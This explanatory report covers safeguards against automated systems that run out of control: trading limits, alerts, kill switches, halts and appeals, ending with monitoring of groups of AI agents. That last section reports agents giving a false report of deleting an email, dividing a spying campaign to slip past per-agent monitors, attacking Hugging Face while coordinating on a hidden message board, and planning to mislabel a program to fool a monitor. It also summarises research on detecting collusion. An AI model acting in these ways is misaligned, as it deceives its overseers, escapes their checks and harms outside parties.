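Outputs that are reasonable individually can add up to a disaster. Knight Capital built up about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions in 45 minutes, or about $148 million a minute. At that average pace, its $2 million limit would have tripped in less than a second if it had been enforced.

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the American market access rule, requires brokers that trade directly on an exchange to have controls designed to systematically limit their financial exposure. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that oversees American brokers, adds that the chief executive must certify the controls every year. The controls can still be ineffective if the limits are too wide. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026* reports that some firms had set unreasonable capital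 and credit thresholds and had not documented why they considered them reasonable.

European rules are more specific. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, lists five limits that firms must apply before an order reaches an exchange. They cover the order's price, value and volume, the number of messages a program sends, and how often a strategy can repeat itself automatically. Traders must not be able to override these limits themselves or avoid them by splitting an order into smaller ones. The briefing is not binding, but the rules it explains are. ESMA had reviewed firms' controls after a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets and found practices "often divergent and not always robust".

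Limits on rate and exposure do little against slow faults. They must apply to the total as well as to each part, because with a limit of $2 billion per stock, an order for 300 different stocks could still reach $600 billion.

### Reconciliation

Reconciliation compares a program's instructions with its actions. If a customer wants 1,000 shares and the program has already bought ten lots of 100, an eleventh lot must be an error. Knight's router no longer had this check. ESMA expects firms to add up the small orders a program sends and compare the total with the original order, to prevent the program from sending orders in a loop.

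The same method works for AI agents. In Anthropic's job-queue experiment, agents sent more than 20,000 requests for every job the system accepted, and comparing the two counts would have revealed the problem. Checking the mailbox would have exposed an agent's false report that it had deleted an email.

Reconciliation can't detect a wrong instruction that a program carries out correctly. Robodebt demanded exactly the sums that its formula produced.

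### Alerts that someone must answer

In May 2022, a trader at a British subsidiary of Citigroup meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The firm's software then processed the order through several layers of safeguards. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the firm's regulators, describes how each layer failed.

| Safeguard | What happened |
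|---|---|
| Limit on the order's total value | The desk had none, although its New York counterpart did |
| Limit per stock | It was $2 billion; the firm later cut it to $250 million |
| Pop-up warning | It contained 711 alerts but displayed 18 at a time, and the trader clicked past it |
| First monitoring team | Its system filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders |
| Second monitoring team | It was on leave, and the team covering for it did not react to 284 alerts |

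Of the 711 alerts, 65 were blocks that the trader could not override. The rest of the order went ahead, and the trading software generated orders worth $196 billion. The trader noticed the mistake about 15 minutes after making it, by which time the software had sold $1.4 billion of shares. The Prudential Regulation Authority fined the firm £33.9 million, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined it another £27.8 million.

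ESMA's briefing addresses some of these failures. It recommends that traders have to actively override a warning, for example by entering the order again. EU rules also require two people or teams to monitor trading in real time, one of them independent of the trader. However, Citigroup had several groups watching, so having multiple monitors is not enough. Each alert needs a named person on duty, and the system needs a safe default, such as pausing new orders after a minute, if that person does not respond.

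An alert can pick up odd behaviour that the owner could not have described precisely enough to set a fixed limit, but it is useless if the fault is over before anyone can read the alert. People also stop using alerts that are usually false alarms. In an earlier incident, Citigroup's software made this problem worse by listing alerts without ranking them by size, so staff worked through them in the order listed.

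### Automatic shut-offs

When people are too slow to intervene, the system has to stop itself. Chiodo and Müller compare this to a nuclear power station, where control rods drop automatically if the reaction grows too fast. They would require a shut-off on algorithms that interact with others, triggered by sudden changes in the speed, scale or pattern of output. EU rules already give trading firms a version of this, the *kill functionality*, which withdraws their orders from the market.

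Chiodo and Müller suggest that a shut-off at $1 million of trades a minute could have saved Knight. Applying that limit to the whole firm would probably have interrupted ordinary business, since Knight was a large broker. It would have made more sense to apply it only to the account where the unwanted positions were building up.

American share markets have automatic halts for the whole market and for individual shares. All share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls by 7% or 13% in a day, and the market closes if it falls by 20%. Individual shares have price bands under a plan called limit up–limit down (LULD). Most large companies' shares can trade only within 5% of their average price over the previous five minutes, and most smaller companies' within 10%. If the best price on offer stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

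The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 97,195 occasions when a price reached the edge of its band, of which 11.1% led to a pause. The others cleared within 15 seconds because someone traded at that price or cancelled the order. A short delay before a shut-off therefore avoids many unnecessary stops, but at Knight's pace, a faulty system would have built up about $37 million in unwanted positions in 15 seconds.

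### Do halts calm markets?

A trading halt gives people time to check whether a price makes sense and to place new orders. It could also cause the panic it is meant to prevent. If investors know that trading will stop once prices have fallen by 7%, those who want to sell have a reason to do so at 6%. Economists call this the *magnet effect*.

The Flash Crash supports the case for halts, because futures prices stopped falling after a pause of only five seconds. China's experience in January 2016 is evidence against them. A new rule stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The rule closed the market twice in its first four trading days, and the regulator suspended the rule. The two thresholds were so close that investors had good reason to sell quickly after the first halt, before the market closed for the day. But Chinese shares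 might have fallen sharply anyway, and the Flash Crash might have ended without the pause.

The American figures don't show whether price bands have reduced the harm from sudden price movements. LULD Plan participants, who include the exchanges that run the bands, believe they have. The annual report recommends no change to the bands, but it counts pauses and does not estimate how prices would have moved without them.

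Overnight trading may provide a useful contrast. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approves bands of 20%, with no automatic pauses, between 9pm and 4am. The exchanges expect to introduce these bands on 6 December 2026 and will study the results before proposing permanent rules. However, far fewer people trade at night, so any difference from daytime trading could have several causes.

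### When a safeguard causes harm

A limit on order size can cause a loss if it blocks an order but the matching order still goes through. In 2018, a Citigroup client wanted to move about 3.5 million shares from another bank, which required a purchase and a matching sale at the same price. Both orders exceeded the exchange's size limit, so the exchange rejected them. Citigroup staff split the purchase into smaller orders and sent orders for 2 million shares in time for the closing auction, but they did not see the alert about the rejected sale until the auction had ended. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and the firm lost $2.7 million.

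Shut-offs can also spread trouble from one firm to another. In the Flash Crash, many trading firms' programs paused automatically when prices moved too sharply. The pauses protected each firm, but together they removed many of the buyers the market needed. Electricity has a similar problem. Chiodo and Müller point out that a blackout could disable the communication networks that companies would need to switch appliances off remotely.

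Designers therefore have to decide what a program should do after it stops. A shop loses little if its repricer leaves yesterday's price in place, but a self-driving car can't simply switch itself off on a motorway.

### Appeals

An appeal route can correct plausible errors that pass every automatic check, because the people affected have facts that the system lacks. It works best if successful appeals lead the agency to question the rule as well as correct the individual decision. If 30 of the first 100 completed appeals succeed for the same reason, the agency should suspend the calculation for everyone until it has checked the rule. Tribunals heard appeals against Robodebt decisions, but their rulings did not lead the agency to suspend the calculation.

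Appeals are designed to come after a decision, and they depend on people recognising the error and having time to contest it. They would not have helped Knight Capital, and a buyer who pays a collusive price is unlikely to appeal.

### Registers, licences and mandatory shut-offs

Most of these safeguards protect a single organisation. Chiodo and Müller also propose a public policy that combines a register of important algorithmic systems, licences for the people or firms that build and use them, and mandatory shut-offs.

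Chiodo and Müller's proposed register would list what each system does, who controls it and where it operates. They accept that registering every system is impossible and that companies would object to revealing trade secrets, so they would cover only the riskiest systems, perhaps starting with governments' own. They calculate that dealing with 70% of systems would address 91% of interactions, because only 9% (30% × 30%) would still be between two systems that nobody had dealt with.

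That calculation works for shut-offs, because one party's shut-off is often enough to end a loop. But it overstates the benefit of a register, which reveals an interaction only if both systems are on it. Registering 70% of systems would fully reveal 49% of the possible pairs, and registering 10% would reveal 1%.

A register could help electricity companies discover that they all plan to charge cars at 2am. It would not have helped with the Amazon book, because the two booksellers' repricers would have fallen below any sensible threshold. Nor would it have helped with Knight, where the fault lay within one firm. Besides raising commercial concerns, publishing how a pricing program responds to price cuts could make tacit collusion easier, because rivals would learn that undercutting it is pointless. A confidential register for regulators would avoid this, but companies could not use it to check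 for collisions themselves.

Licences have a precedent in finance, where FINRA requires people who design or significantly modify trading algorithms to register. Chiodo and Müller argue that licences would educate developers, deter carelessness and cost relatively little. They do not estimate the cost, which would depend heavily on who needed a licence. Anyone can now set up a pricing agent by writing a paragraph of instructions, so a broad rule would cover ordinary shopkeepers. A licence might not have helped at Knight, which was already a regulated broker.

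Mandatory shut-offs have the strongest case of the three. They don't require a company to reveal how its algorithm works, and they can protect people who deal with the company as well as its owner. Regulators would still have to make sure the limits are tight enough to matter, and experience with the market access rule suggests this needs regular inspection.

### Groups of AI agents

Safeguards on individual agents can fail when several agents work together. Suppose a shop has 20 purchasing agents, each of which may spend up to $1,000 without approval. All of them notice that one product is running low, and each orders $900 worth. Each order looks sensible in its agent's log and is within the limit, so the shop would have to check the combined record to see that it bought $18,000 worth of the product when it needed only $900 worth.

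People can exploit this gap. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, August 2026) describes a hacking group that used Claude to divide a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks, then gave them to separate agents. Anderson cites research showing that monitoring agents one by one fails when work is divided like this. As far as he knows, all current monitoring checks agents one by one.

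Agents can also coordinate without anyone's help. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had set up a hidden message board, and some justified continuing by saying that their peers were doing it. OpenAI once cleared the board without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually built another. OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring for the test, so the incident doesn't prove that monitoring would have failed.

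One response is to collect every agent's records in one place and look for departures from normal behaviour. *LumiMAS* (2025) presents a system that does this, learning what is normal from more than 2,000 fault-free runs of each application. Half of the 200 logs in its test set contained failures, a much higher share than most businesses would see. Suppose a detector catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of normal runs. On that test set, 95% of its alarms would be correct. If only one run in 1,000 failed, fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct, and staff would soon learn to ignore them.

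Another approach is to judge agents by their effect on the group. *Colosseum* (2026) gives agents a shared task and uses a form of regret to measure whether some of them gain an advantage by working together. A language model separately scores their conversations. When two agents had a secret channel but no instruction to collude, both measures showed signs of collusion across the nineteen models tested. Using both helps because agents may talk about a scheme they never carry out, or carry one out without discussing it.

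Researchers can also look for collusion inside the models. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) trains detectors on agents' *activations*, the numbers a model computes as it writes, to find collusion that might not show up in transcripts. Detectors trained on agents told to collude worked only partly on collusion that arose without instructions, which an owner is less likely to expect.

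False alarms are a particular problem in detecting collusion, because honest teamwork can look like collusion. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) tests detectors on groups of agents that discuss a question for four rounds and then vote. Some groups contain secret colluders, while others only look suspicious because their members coordinate honestly in private, openly state a preference, or refuse instructions to collude. A detector that flags these innocent groups may be reacting to private messages or to the word "collude" in an instruction.

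Only someone who runs a model can read its activations. When agents from several companies operate in one market, the marketplace or exchange is in the best position to keep a combined record, though it could record only their actions and any messages sent through it.

Anderson recommends using a monitor from a different model family than the agents it checks, because copies of one model tend to fail in the same way at the same time. He also warns that training agents against a monitor may teach them to hide bad behaviour from it. Anthropic has seen agents deceive a simpler monitor without such training. It told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about each other. One planned to make its Rust version identify itself as TypeScript, so that a rival's monitoring program would leave it running. A monitor that relied on that label would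 have reported no problem.
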